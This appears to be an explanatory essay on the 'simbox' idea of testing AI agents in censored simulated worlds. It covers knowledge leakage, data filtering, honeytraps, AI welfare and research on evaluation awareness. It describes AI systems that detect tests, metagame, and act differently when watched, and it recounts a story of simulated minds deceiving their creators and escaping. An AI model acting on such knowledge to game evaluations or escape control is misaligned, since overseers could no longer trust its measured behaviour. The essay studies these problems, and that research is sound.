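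### Where knowledge gets in

Cannell thinks it is easy to keep simulated agents ignorant of the outside world, because a mind absorbs only the patterns of the world it grows up in. The agents would have no words for computation or simulation, and their senses would suit their own world's physics. Someone raised in a cartoon, he writes, would have no more reason to accept our world as real than we have to accept one with four dimensions of space. He also thinks intelligence would not make up for the missing knowledge. A von Neumann in 400 BCE would be at best another Plato, and Cannell puts the containment risk from such a mind at close to zero.

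Plato's cave is better evidence about whether an agent could escape than about whether it would become suspicious. Plato described prisoners who have spent their lives in a cave and take the shadows on its wall for the real world. He thought of this without knowing about computers, but the idea gave him no power over anyone who might exist outside his own world, and no information about them. An agent that reached the same idea in a simbox would be almost as harmless. But it might start to wonder whether somebody was watching, and that alone could change how it behaves. The test can therefore fail even while the agent is still contained.

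Training data is the main way an agent could learn about the outside world, but the designers of a simbox control everything their agents read and hear. Cannell would also restrict the transfer of knowledge from one simulation to another.

Language is harder to control, because agents have to learn it from somebody. If the first villagers speak modern English, they pass on a vocabulary that people have used for decades to talk about machines. The language models that play the background characters were also trained on text from the internet. Developers can search the dialogue for forbidden words, but the search can miss a modern idea that a villager expresses in old-fashioned words.

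The simulated world may have faults. The software works out details only where an agent is looking, so a careful agent might count the stones in a wall, return a year later and get a different number. Curious agents are the most likely to notice, and Cannell wants curious agents because his tests also measure inventiveness. One reply is that agents notice a fault only if it violates their expectations, and agents who have always lived with changeable walls will think them normal. Developers can also pause the world, repair the fault and restart from an earlier moment, but only if they notice the fault too. In a world with magic, an agent can already explain a changed wall as the work of a spirit. That explanation doesn't involve computers, but it does involve an unseen being who interferes with the world.

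An agent might also suspect a simulation if its world looks too well arranged. Real history does not compress centuries of technology into a handful of spells, or end by making the victor choose between his own life and everyone else's. Cannell describes a good simbox as the story of someone who comes of age, gains great powers and then saves or destroys the world, and an agent that knew any stories might recognise the plot.

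Human participants bring their knowledge of our world into the simulation. Even if the people guiding the first generation (Cannell calls this guidance "divine intervention") never revealed any of it, their pupils would remember teachers who came from nowhere and seemed to know everything, and would presumably tell their children about them.

Last, an agent could find clues to the outside world in the structure of its own mind. To save memory, Cannell would run perhaps a hundred copies of an agent that share most of what they learn. Copies in the same world might notice that strangers had their skills and memories, so he would spread them over a hundred worlds. But each copy would then learn almost a hundred times faster than its own experience could explain. His shortcut of building circuits from early agents into the next generation could also carry over traces of the worlds where those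 agents grew up.

### How much a clever mind can infer

The best-known argument against relying on an AI's ignorance is *That Alien Message*, a short story Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2008. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to change brightness, one each second. The changes encode a picture, and after a month and a half people have received about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte. The stars then stop changing for ten years. By the time a second picture arrives, physicists have a theory that the first shows objects in five-dimensional space, and the second fits it. From a few more pictures, they work out much of the physics of the senders' universe.

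The humans eventually conclude that their universe is a simulation running on a computer in the senders' universe. The senders are slow and not very bright, and believe they are patiently teaching somebody to say "rock". The humans pretend to be stupid, study the senders and get free without the senders ever suspecting anything.

Limited data does limit what a boxed AI can learn, but Yudkowsky argues that this limit lies far above anything humans have achieved. A single bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. So *n* bits can at best pick out one possibility from 2ⁿ equally likely ones, and 20 bits are enough to single out one in about a million. He thinks a superintelligence would have thought of general relativity, at least as one hypothesis, after seeing three webcam frames of a falling apple, which is far less than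 an agent living in a simulated village would see.

The story also contains the best reply to its own argument. Yudkowsky notes that an observer can learn nothing about a quantity from a bit that is uncorrelated with it across all the worlds the observer considers possible. Simbox designers want what their agents see to be as little correlated with our world as possible. Yudkowsky's aliens sent pictures of their own universe, but a simbox would show its agents an invented one whose physics need not resemble ours. An agent that worked out every law of its simulated world would still know little about our chemistry, and less about our psychology. The humans in the story also began with modern science and had half a billion years to think while three days passed for the senders, but Cannell doubts that early AGI will run much faster than real time.

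However, any world that people make will reflect them to some degree. Its languages, its history and its idea of a fair magical puzzle all come from human minds, and a capable enough AI might infer the world's makers from them. Nobody knows how capable it would have to be. Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligence, while Cannell wants to test agents at about human level or slightly above, and both could be right about their own case. If so, censoring will work worst on the most capable agents, which are the ones people most need to test.

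Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took up the problem after Chalmers. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), he defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem", reviewed the shortcomings of existing solutions and proposed a more secure protocol. He claimed only that better confinement might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) raised a concern more relevant to Cannell's plan, that testing a system of human-level intelligence might itself be unsafe.

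A delay is more useful in a simbox than in the situation Yampolskiy considered. People who want to benefit from a superintelligence have to listen to it, perhaps for years, and each answer gives it a chance to influence them. A simbox only has to hold a weaker agent for one run, and nobody needs to take the agent's advice. The judges read its thoughts, but an agent that doesn't know it has readers cannot tailor its thoughts to them. If it finds out, it can try to influence the judges, so containment also depends on censoring knowledge of the outside world.

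### Gods who keep score

Cannell dismisses the idea of agents waking up and hacking their way out as bad science fiction. He considers religion the larger challenge. If agents believe that a god will judge them after death, they have a selfish reason to behave well, and the test's judges can't tell whether the agents' kindness is real.

Even a faint belief could have this effect. Suppose a wholly selfish agent would gain *g* by keeping a useful spell to itself, and believes there is a probability *q* that a god will punish it for this with a loss of *L*. It will share the spell whenever

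*q* × *L* > *g*.

If *g* is 10 and *L* is 100,000, any *q* above one in ten thousand is enough. Since hell is supposed to last forever, *L* can be arbitrarily large. An agent could therefore be nearly an atheist and still score as highly moral.

The judges could try to separate the two motives by reading the agents' thoughts, but Cannell fears this would take too many resources if they had to do it for nearly every important decision. He would rather design worlds whose religions have no divine judgement, or whose gods judge something unrelated to altruism. He doesn't mind a belief in an afterlife, as long as it carries no reward or punishment for how people treated each other.

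Human history makes him uneasy about this. Belief in an afterlife with some kind of judgement seems to have arisen again and again, and he remarks that if our own world is a simbox, it seems poorly designed. The Aztec religion came closer to what he needs, because a soul's destination depended largely on how the person died. There was a special paradise for people who drowned or whom lightning struck. He takes some hope from Confucianism, which paid little attention to an afterlife, and from the variety of Greek philosophy. (Plato is a poor example here, since he ended the *Republic* with a judgement of the dead.)

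Replacing one kind of divine judgement with another has side effects. The Aztecs also promised warriors who died in battle a place beside the sun, and agents raised on that belief might be more violent than their architecture alone would make them. Designers can write the first religion, but they can't stop inventive agents from revising it over several generations. They could at least measure how much religion affects behaviour by running one architecture in two sets of worlds, one where agents are taught that the gods reward kindness and one where they aren't. If the agents are much kinder in the first set, the belief accounts for some of their kindness.

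### Models that have read the internet

Today's AI systems know far more about the outside world than Cannell's untaught villagers would. Large language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, which includes writing about computers, AI, and how to test AI, including Cannell's proposal. These models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. Cannell wrote in 2022 that "by no means should we share that precious, dangerous data bounty with untested AGI", but developers have trained their systems on that data.

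Asking a model to forget what it knows does not work well. *ExAnte* (2025) tested whether models could reason as though it were an earlier date. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o and Claude both relied on later knowledge in about 87 percent of their responses. On a set of factual questions, explicit instructions reduced this significantly for both, but Gemini Pro stayed at around 90 percent under most conditions. Models with better recall also tended to leak more later knowledge. Developers using a simbox would therefore have to keep knowledge of the outside world out of the model from the start.

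One way to keep knowledge out of a model is to filter its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with text about potentially dangerous biology. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strictest filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4 percent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 percent from a shorter final stage. A less strict version used a small AI classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged in the final stage. The filtered models did far worse on questions about the removed subject and no worse on unrelated ones. They still lacked most of the removed knowledge after the researchers tried to teach it to them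 with up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens.

These are good results for censoring, but the filtered models could still answer well when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Filtering removed the facts but not the ability to use them. An agent in a simbox might similarly never have heard of simulations and still understand the idea at once if another inhabitant, or a careless human player, explained it.

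O'Brien and colleagues also found it hard to measure what a model doesn't know. On the multiple-choice exam they started from, always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so they had to remove the questions that models could answer by such tricks. Simbox developers would also face another problem, because asking an agent whether it knows what a computer is would teach it the word. They would have to question a copy of the agent and keep that copy out of the simulated world afterwards.

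A simbox filter would also have to remove far more material, including anything about computers, software, AI or experiments on AI, a great deal of fiction, and every passing mention of a website. Little of the modern internet would be left, so it would be simpler to use text written before computers existed.

### Models from before the computer

Several groups have trained language models only on old texts, mostly to study history or to see what a model can discover for itself. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) extends the method to Polish, using 3.1 billion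 words from before 1918.

All of these projects had to deal with text from the wrong period. Some old books have modern introductions and footnotes, and some modern documents have the wrong date. The talkie team built a classifier to remove anachronistic documents, but an early version of the model could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his New Deal laws. The full-sized model could give details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

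Luo and colleagues were stricter, removing library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notices and building their model's vocabulary only from the old texts. They asked it about 1,168 events from after 1913. The version trained most heavily to follow instructions gave answers that showed real knowledge of about seven events (0.6 percent), and also gave the right year for 0.1 percent. The researchers traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library catalogues, which often date a journal by its first issue. A journal founded before 1913 could therefore bring in volumes from decades later.

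A model that remembers little will also reveal little of what has leaked in, and the version with a leak rate below one percent showed real knowledge of only 20 percent of the events before 1913. When the talkie team trained their model to hold conversations, its score on events before its cutoff rose from 9 to 53 percent and its leak rate tripled from 0.3 to 0.9 percent, though one version of TypewriterLM improved without leaking more. Luo and colleagues expect leaks to get harder to control as models grow. They add that their test would miss subtler leaks, such as modern social values, which would matter a good deal to judges trying to measure altruism.

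The loss of ability is large, but part of it comes from testing the models on modern material. TypewriterLM chose the sensible continuation of an everyday scene 36 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with about half as many parameters, managed 66 percent. Those scenes were in modern English. When the researchers kept only the timeless ones and rewrote them in the prose of around 1800, TypewriterLM rose to 40 percent and Qwen3-4B fell to 54, which cut the gap from 30 points to 14. Levine and colleagues compared talkie, which learned from old text, with a model of the same design trained on the web with the same amount of computing. Talkie did worse on average, but removing anachronistic questions roughly halved the difference, and the two were similar at understanding language and handling numbers.

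Poor scanning explains some of what remains. In controlled experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Modern AI transcribes more accurately, but the talkie team found that it tended to insert modern facts into the old text. The team also used Claude to judge their model's answers during training, and an early version learned to answer in listicles. A simbox whose villagers and landscapes came from a modern language model could be contaminated in the same ways, and its agents could pick up a modern chatbot's habits even if no forbidden facts got through.

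A cutoff in 1913 or 1930 would still be too late for Cannell. Either one excludes the computer but keeps Plato's cave, and the later one also includes robots, a word that Karel Čapek introduced in a 1920 play. Both keep a great deal about divine judgement, and Luo and colleagues took some of their practice conversations from catechisms, the question-and-answer books that churches use to teach doctrine. Far less text survives from societies as simple as the ones Cannell wants, so somebody would have to invent most of the training text.

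It is also unclear how long a capable model would stay ignorant. The talkie team showed their old-text models a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The models did far worse than counterparts trained on modern text, and every success was a single simple line or a small change to an example. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. Still, a model trained on text from before digital computers had written a working program, and performance improved slowly with model size. The team would like to find out whether such models can arrive at later inventions on their own, such as the ideas in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. That experiment would be very useful to simbox designers, because an agent that can reinvent the computer has much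 of what it needs to form the idea of a simulation.

### Raising a model on a slightly false world

In *Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed keeping models ignorant in a different way. Developers were already training models partly on synthetic data, text written by other models, because it could be cleaner and more useful than ordinary web pages. Millidge expected some later models to learn almost entirely from such text, with perhaps a final stage on real data to get them used to our world. Their makers would then control everything the models had read. He described such models as extremely skilled but "incredibly sheltered".

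Millidge cites Cannell but thinks a fantasy world is probably far from what developers need. He would describe a world almost identical to ours and change a few details that matter to an AI planning a takeover. The model might learn of a software flaw that engineers have already repaired, or of a supplier that accepts every order when the real one screens them. It might read that certain methods for inspecting its thoughts do not work, although they do. He calls these planted opportunities "honeytraps". A model that wanted to seize power would try to use them, and the developers would be watching for the attempt.

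The forum post *My disagreements with “AGI ruin”* directly answers Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try. It argues that an AI facing such traps would almost certainly not know whether it was in a test or the real world, so developers could catch treachery before it became dangerous.

The evidence so far is mixed. Millidge predicted that nobody could unlock knowledge a model had never acquired, and the filtering experiments largely support him, except when somebody supplies the knowledge in the prompt. But his plan also requires models to believe false things, which is harder. O'Brien and colleagues added invented biology to their training data, but it did little to suppress knowledge of the real subject. It often improved their filtered models' scores on the real subject, perhaps because it taught them enough vocabulary to guess well. The researchers suspected that the documents,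 produced one at a time, had not given the models a coherent false belief. A commenter on *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a later forum post, quoted research on models trained on invented documents. That research found that beliefs contradicting basic knowledge of the world were brittle, and that the models represented them differently from real knowledge. The commenter thought larger models might treat more invented material this way.

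Both findings concern models that had also learned from a lot of real text. A model trained on invented text from the start would have less to compare the lies with, and a false report about one supplier contradicts very little. Millidge's plan might therefore work better than these experiments suggest, at least until the final stage of training on real data. It also has an advantage over Cannell's, because the tested model has learned about computers, companies and AI, which makes it more like the one people would use. But that knowledge also gives the model every concept it needs to assess whether an opportunity is too good to be true.

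## What the tests cost, and what is owed to the systems inside

Censoring keeps out the internet, the cheapest source of training data, so critics have asked whether any developer could afford a simbox. Cannell thinks it would cost very little extra. Anyone trying to build AGI will need some number of training runs, N, to get the design right. A developer who does all of these in simulated worlds needs only one more, a final run in the real world, which raises the total from N to N + 1, or by 5 percent if N is twenty.

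Cannell made this case in the comments under his 2022 post, and he also put a price on the final run. He assumed that a network the size of a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second and needs about 30 years of experience, or 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁶ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁵ operations.

He equated this to 300 GPU-years (a GPU is the kind of chip developers use to train AI) and less than $10 million at 2022 prices, which he called nearly nothing.

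The arithmetic is sound. It implies about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip, roughly the top speed of the best GPUs of 2022, and a rental price of just under $4 an hour. Real training runs usually reach less than half a chip's top speed, so $25 million might be more realistic, which is still a small sum for a company that trains leading models.

The figure of 30 years of experience is much more doubtful. A person learns to speak and read from perhaps a few hundred million words, while leading language models learn from more than ten trillion. Cannell expects AGI to learn about as efficiently as a person because he expects it to work like a brain. If it needed a thousand times as much experience, the final run would cost up to $10 billion.

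The N + 1 formula also treats all runs as equally large. Developers today run most of their experiments on small models and use the results to predict how one very large run will turn out. But a small model can't show what a highly capable one would do with power, so a simbox has to test agents near full size. Developers could otherwise skip many of those large runs.

Simulating a whole society would add to the cost. Beren Millidge, who later proposed raising models on slightly false data, told Cannell that the tests would need hundreds or thousands of agents over long periods. Cannell's 10²⁵ operations cover only one lifetime of experience. Ansa's valley had thirty learning agents. If each lived for thirty years, the valley would cost up to $300 million at Cannell's price, and the 200 valleys in that example would cost up to $60 billion. Cannell would have copies in a hundred worlds pool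 what they learn, so each might grow up on about four months of its own experience. That could cut the cost to $600 million, but a childhood, a drought and a war would have to fit into those four months.

### Doing without human data

Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organisation METR, objected that training a system entirely in simulation wastes computing power when developers could use human data. A page of a chemistry textbook may sum up decades of laboratory work, and an agent that can't read it has to repeat that work or go without the knowledge.

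Millidge developed the same objection further. Training is fast because civilisation has already produced the data. Developers can't import all of that data into a censored world, so they would have to reproduce the process that generated it, which he thought would be more like simulating a civilisation than simulating one agent. He considered building a single master world and testing every design on its data, so that one simulation would serve all the tests. But whether an agent turns out altruistic may depend on what it has experienced, so developers would want many different worlds and would have to simulate each one.

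Cannell replied that an agent learns from its own life, so there is no dataset to rebuild. A child raised in an ancient town has as many waking hours as one raised today, and takes no more computing power to simulate. Software can generate the town, as video games already do, with little computing power compared with running the agents' minds. Censored training would be more expensive only if agents learned worse in old or invented worlds, and he saw no reason they would.

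This is a good answer if the aim is to raise an agent like a clever ancient Greek. But people in ancient towns knew very little chemistry, and most of what makes a modern adult capable comes from other people's work. Cannell accepts that his agents would lack this knowledge, and relies on that to keep them harmless. So the two men partly disagreed about what the runs are for. Millidge was estimating the cost of an agent with modern abilities, while Cannell had in mind one with a promising character but little education.

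The pseudonymous writer janus objected that nobody knows how to grow language from scratch with modest resources. Artificial agents have invented simple signals for simple games, but nothing close to a human language. Cannell's plan would let the agents learn an existing language from people, background characters and books, keeping out only modern knowledge and anything else that doesn't fit the setting. This answers janus's objection, but it lets in the borrowed words and ideas that make censoring difficult.

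Cannell asked Millidge to set language models aside. He saw an obvious path to AGI in DeepMind's work, which had tested new designs in more and more complex games, and he thought DeepMind was in effect already using simboxes. As evidence of how quickly agents can learn, he cited VPT, a *Minecraft* player that trained on the equivalent of about ten years of play. But VPT, which OpenAI built, learned mainly by imitating videos that people had posted online, so it is a better example for Barnes than for Cannell.

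Leading developers have since taken the path Cannell wanted to set aside, and in 2026 they still begin by training their models on an enormous amount of human writing. They then train the models at length in artificial settings, often on programming or mathematics problems that software can check. This later stage is closer to what Cannell had in mind and has become very important, but it works so well partly because the first stage has already taught the models to read a problem and recognize a program.

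Human data is not always necessary. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, and beat an earlier version that had studied human games. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games in a few days. Village life has no score to show who is winning, and Cannell doesn't want his agents to have one.

### What a company in a race would give up

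A company that stopped using internet data would have nothing to sell. An agent from a fantasy valley can't review a contract or explain a diagnosis, and even models trained on real books from before the computer could barely write a line of modern code. Companies also rely on each generation of models to help pay for the next and to help build it, and Ansa could do neither.

A company could keep selling ordinary models and run a simbox alongside them. The simulated runs would then add to its ordinary runs rather than replace them, so twenty runs would become about forty instead of twenty-one. The company would also lose time, because developers have to see how one design turns out before they can improve it. If each round takes four months, ten rounds take more than three years, and a rival that skipped them could release several generations of models in that time.

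This makes voluntary use unlikely, as McCluskey feared, but it has little bearing on whether the tests are worth their price. Carmakers would also save money by skipping crash tests, but all of them are required to run the tests, so none loses business to a rival that doesn't.

*A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, the 2023 call for an open-source simbox, proposes that developers share the cost, since the text it requires would be too expensive for every laboratory to produce its own. It suggests spending billions of dollars on perhaps three big projects. Developers would pay people to write a large amount of text set in the simulated world, with the help of language models, and to adapt real works on subjects such as logic and mathematics. Three other people would check each piece for forbidden knowledge. The world might be medieval, and the AIs might have jobs such as running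 a chain of bakeries for human-controlled characters. The post also describes a religion for the AIs, in which a god visits once every 500 years and tells everyone to do whatever they want.

Whether billions would be enough depends on how efficiently the AI learns. Suppose a checker reads 15,000 words an hour and earns $25. Checking a billion words three times would take 200,000 hours and cost $5 million, which is easily affordable. A leading model might need ten trillion words, and checking alone would then cost $50 billion. A shared project reduces Millidge's problem but doesn't remove it. Cannell's hope for an AI that learns like a child also matters here, because such an AI would need fewer words.

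### If the agents can suffer

The same post proposes treating some of the AIs horribly on purpose. An AI that is released into our world will find out that people deceived it and destroyed its predecessors, and it may want revenge. The post would have human-controlled characters insult AIs, lie to them and kill other AIs in front of them, to see whether the survivors stay loyal once they have power. It says this might be very cruel and calls for a public debate. One reader replied that the whole plan could be "ridiculously unethical", since nobody inside could give informed consent, and that the treatment might turn an AI against people.

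The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "mind crime" for this kind of wrong. The Alignment Forum defines it as mistreating a computational process that has moral value, and notes that it can be a catastrophe even if the AI affects nothing outside its box. Better containment therefore does not prevent it.

Nobody knows whether simulated agents would be conscious. MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, cites estimates of at least a 4.5 percent chance that conscious AI existed in 2025 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Cannell's agents would be stronger candidates for consciousness than most, because he wants them to have brainlike minds, friendships and something to lose. Perhaps an agent could have the interests that an altruism test requires without feeling anything, but developers would be taking a risk by assuming so.

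Even the background characters in a simulation might matter morally. Arbital's *Mindcrime* points out that the best way to predict a person may be to build a model so detailed that it is a person. A language model playing a shopkeeper for five minutes probably comes nowhere near that level of detail, but it is harder to be sure about a character who has to remain convincing as a grieving parent for years.

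Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. They think aligning such systems could easily wrong them, through suffering, systematic deception or wrongful destruction. Their example is Emma, a simulated brain averaged from scans of thousands of people. She goes through the equivalent of millions of years of disordered processing, some of it resembling dreams or psychosis, before she can think clearly and enters a virtual environment for safety testing. Much of the harm in a simbox project might likewise be done to early designs that never worked well enough to be worth testing.

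Bradley and Saad see a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems until people have resolved these problems, though they do not say that ethical alignment is impossible. A simbox involves nearly everything that worries them. Its agents live in confinement under constant surveillance, and the test fails unless they are deceived about the nature of their world.

A simbox might be kinder than ordinary AI training in one respect. *AI Welfare Risks*, a paper accepted by the journal *Philosophical Studies*, argues that reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) and restrictions on behaviour could harm near-future AI systems. Simbox agents never receive the judges' scores, and they can do as they like within their world. Many of them might have lives worth living. But the designers send droughts, set up wars, and stop worlds where nothing informative is happening.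 Ansa's example had 6,000 learning agents across 200 valleys, and 1,595 of them stayed dead in the 55 valleys where the victor chose to rule for ever.

Cannell proposes reducing the agents' capacity for pain, archiving them instead of deleting them, and reviving them later. Reducing pain would help, but it might change the test's result, because an agent that has hardly suffered may not understand why suffering matters to others. Reducing pain also wouldn't address the deception.

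Archiving an agent is cheap. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections, so an agent that stored one byte for each would fill 100 terabytes, or about $2,000 worth of hard disks at $20 a terabyte. An unplugged disk uses no electricity. Reviving the agent would cost far more. On Cannell's figures, it would need about ten of the best GPUs of 2022, which together draw about 7 kilowatts, as much as six American homes. Another thirty years of life would cost up to $10 million, the same as his final training run. Computers will get cheaper, which is a good reason to wait, but the agents would then depend on somebody in the future deciding to pay.

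In *Crystal Nights* (2008), the science-fiction writer Greg Egan imagined a project that makes such a promise. Daniel Cliff, a billionaire, wants to evolve intelligent beings inside an extremely fast computer. The best researcher in the field refuses to help because evolution works through failure and death. Daniel says she must be grateful to exist, despite what her ancestors went through. She answers that nobody inflicted their suffering deliberately, and that humans could not have existed any other way. He argues that somebody with worse intentions will do it if he doesn't, and she asks how his project would stop them.

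Daniel goes ahead without her. His crablike creatures, the Phites, are slow to develop language, so he starves them until they need it, and hundreds of millions of tribes die out. He tells himself that their suffering is shallow. When they finally talk, he looks through a list of their topics and finds "grief". He abolishes death that night, but the computer has no room for more inhabitants, so he also stops them from having children. Later, a Phite called Primo asks whether Daniel could have saved his parents. Daniel says he can bring them back, but the Phites must first build him a bigger computer. He can't bring back earlier generations, because he didn't keep the information.

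Daniel is crueller than Cannell's developers would need to be, and more reckless, since he gives the Phites laboratory equipment in our world and they use it to escape. But he is not indifferent to suffering, and he stops the killing as soon as he is convinced that the Phites are conscious. By then most of the deaths have happened. Developers in a race would have the same reason to be slow to accept that their systems are conscious.

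Cannell's agents would at least have a better chance of returning than Primo's ancestors. But their testers couldn't tell them this, because a promise of return would spoil the test in the same way a belief in divine judgement would.

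## What happens when the system suspects a test

Cannell censors his worlds so that the agents don't behave well just because they are being watched. An agent that suspects it has observers may behave well because it cares about the people around it, or because it is selfish and cautious. Either kind of agent would teach a starving village its spell, so the judges would learn very little about how the agent would act if it thought no one was watching.

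Bad behaviour also becomes harder to interpret. An agent might rob a villager because it thinks its world is a game and the villager isn't real. The judges would then reject a design that might have treated real people well. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes how a model may correctly recognise a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that the testers want it to obey a dangerous instruction, when it ought to refuse.

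Most of the evidence about suspicion comes from large language models, which developers test in simulated workplaces before release. A model might play the assistant at an invented company whose managers order it to ignore wrongdoing, while a second model writes the emails and files it reads. Developers don't censor what the tested model knows, so these experiments show what happens when they rely only on a realistic scene to hide the test.

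### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues introduced the term in 2025. They found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use substantially better than chance, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026).

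A model can register internally that it is probably in a test without writing so, or it can write "this looks like a test" and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. The test result is in doubt only if the recognition changes what the model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, makes a similar distinction. It defines "verbalized metagaming" as written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" as also acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was supposed to measure.

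Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal signal with the written one in six openly available models. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was told it was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in the network's activity to build a probe, a simple detector that scores how test-like a new prompt is. They tried the probe on real conversations with ChatGPT and on questions from an honesty benchmark. They measured how often it ranked a random test question as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer of every model.

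This result is moderate, and choosing the best layer makes it look stronger than it is. Still, the models did carry some information about being in a test, and they hardly ever mentioned it. The researchers had another AI system grade 3,000 answers from each model for signs of awareness, on a scale from 0 to 3, and at least 93.9 percent of every model's answers scored 0. The probe's scores for how test-like the questions were did not predict these grades well. The correlation never reached 0.19, and was mostly no better than a randomly chosen direction in the network would give. The internal signal can cause models to mention tests, though it usually doesn't. When the researchers artificially pushed the network's activity towards the "evaluator" side, the models remarked on tests more often, and the average grade of the most responsive one rose by about 1.5 points.

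Heidari and her colleagues also examined one family of models, Olmo 3, at four stages of training. The distinction between tests and real use was already present in the base models, which had only learned to predict text, and it became clearer once developers trained them on example conversations. This fits Cannell's view that outside knowledge causes the problem, since a base model can only have learned the distinction from its training text.

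Silent recognition is a serious problem for a simbox, because its judges depend on reading thoughts. Researchers can't easily tell whether a detector catches it, because they don't know when it is there. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to print a section sign (§) whenever it recognises a test, but never to mention the test in words. The sign has no earlier association with testing, so it would mean nothing to a judge reading the text. The researchers know from the sign exactly when the model was aware, so they can check their detectors against it.

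### How well models recognise tests

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognises tests. They gave a fresh copy of the model complete records of GPT-5.2 at work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The test records came from tests for scheming or cheating and from ordinary tests of mathematics and programming, including private ones that the model could not have seen before. The copy labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records in each of these groups as tests. It also labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, often because the user was informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

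The copy seems to have relied mostly on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions, which better disguises could remove. The experiment also presented a test as one of two possibilities, a strong hint, whereas a model busy with a task may never consider whether it is being tested. Researchers therefore treat how often a model recognizes a test when asked as closer to an upper limit on its awareness, and how often it mentions one unprompted as a lower limit.

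The lower limit is much lower, but it isn't small. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. In one, it wrote, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Anthropic did not think this undermined its conclusion that the model was safe, but called it an "urgent sign that our evaluation scenarios need to be made more realistic". Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2 percent of runs in one group of alignment tests and 26.8 percent in the other, compared with 0.018 percent of conversations in real use, or about one in 5,600.

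Those figures count only remarks about alignment tests. A model can also reason about graders and monitors without deciding whether it is in a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this metagaming, a term from role-playing games for choosing a character's actions using knowledge the character doesn't have. GPT-5.2 metagamed in 62 to 76 percent of the alignment tests and in 0.12 percent of real conversations.

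Metagaming seems to grow during ordinary training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed OpenAI's o3 through a stage of reinforcement learning meant only to make it more capable. The share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this stage included no alignment tasks and came before any safety training. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because metagaming also increased in tests where the reasoning stayed about the same length. A model rewarded for solving problems presumably benefits from working out how its solutions will be checked. Cannell's agents never receive their scores, so they would at least lack this incentive.

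The o3 transcripts also show that searching a model's thoughts for suspicion can be difficult. As training went on, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever was checking its work, and the researchers found these terms only by reading a great many transcripts. The judges of a simbox would have a harder task. An agent that has never heard of experiments might think of its testers as spirits or ancestors, and the judges would have to tell dangerous suspicion from ordinary religion.

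### What suspicion does to behaviour

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that o3's remarks about tests had a causal effect on how often it misbehaved. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed how often models complied with harmful requests by manipulating their internal representations of being in a test. Heidari and her colleagues report that Hua and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of intervention to make test-aware models behave more as they would in real use.

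The size of the effect in general is less clear. Among the 2026 papers that Heidari and colleagues cite, one by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff concludes that awareness has a limited effect on behaviour, while one by Aranguri and Bloom concludes that spoken awareness inflates measured safety. Both could be right, since they may have studied different models or tests.

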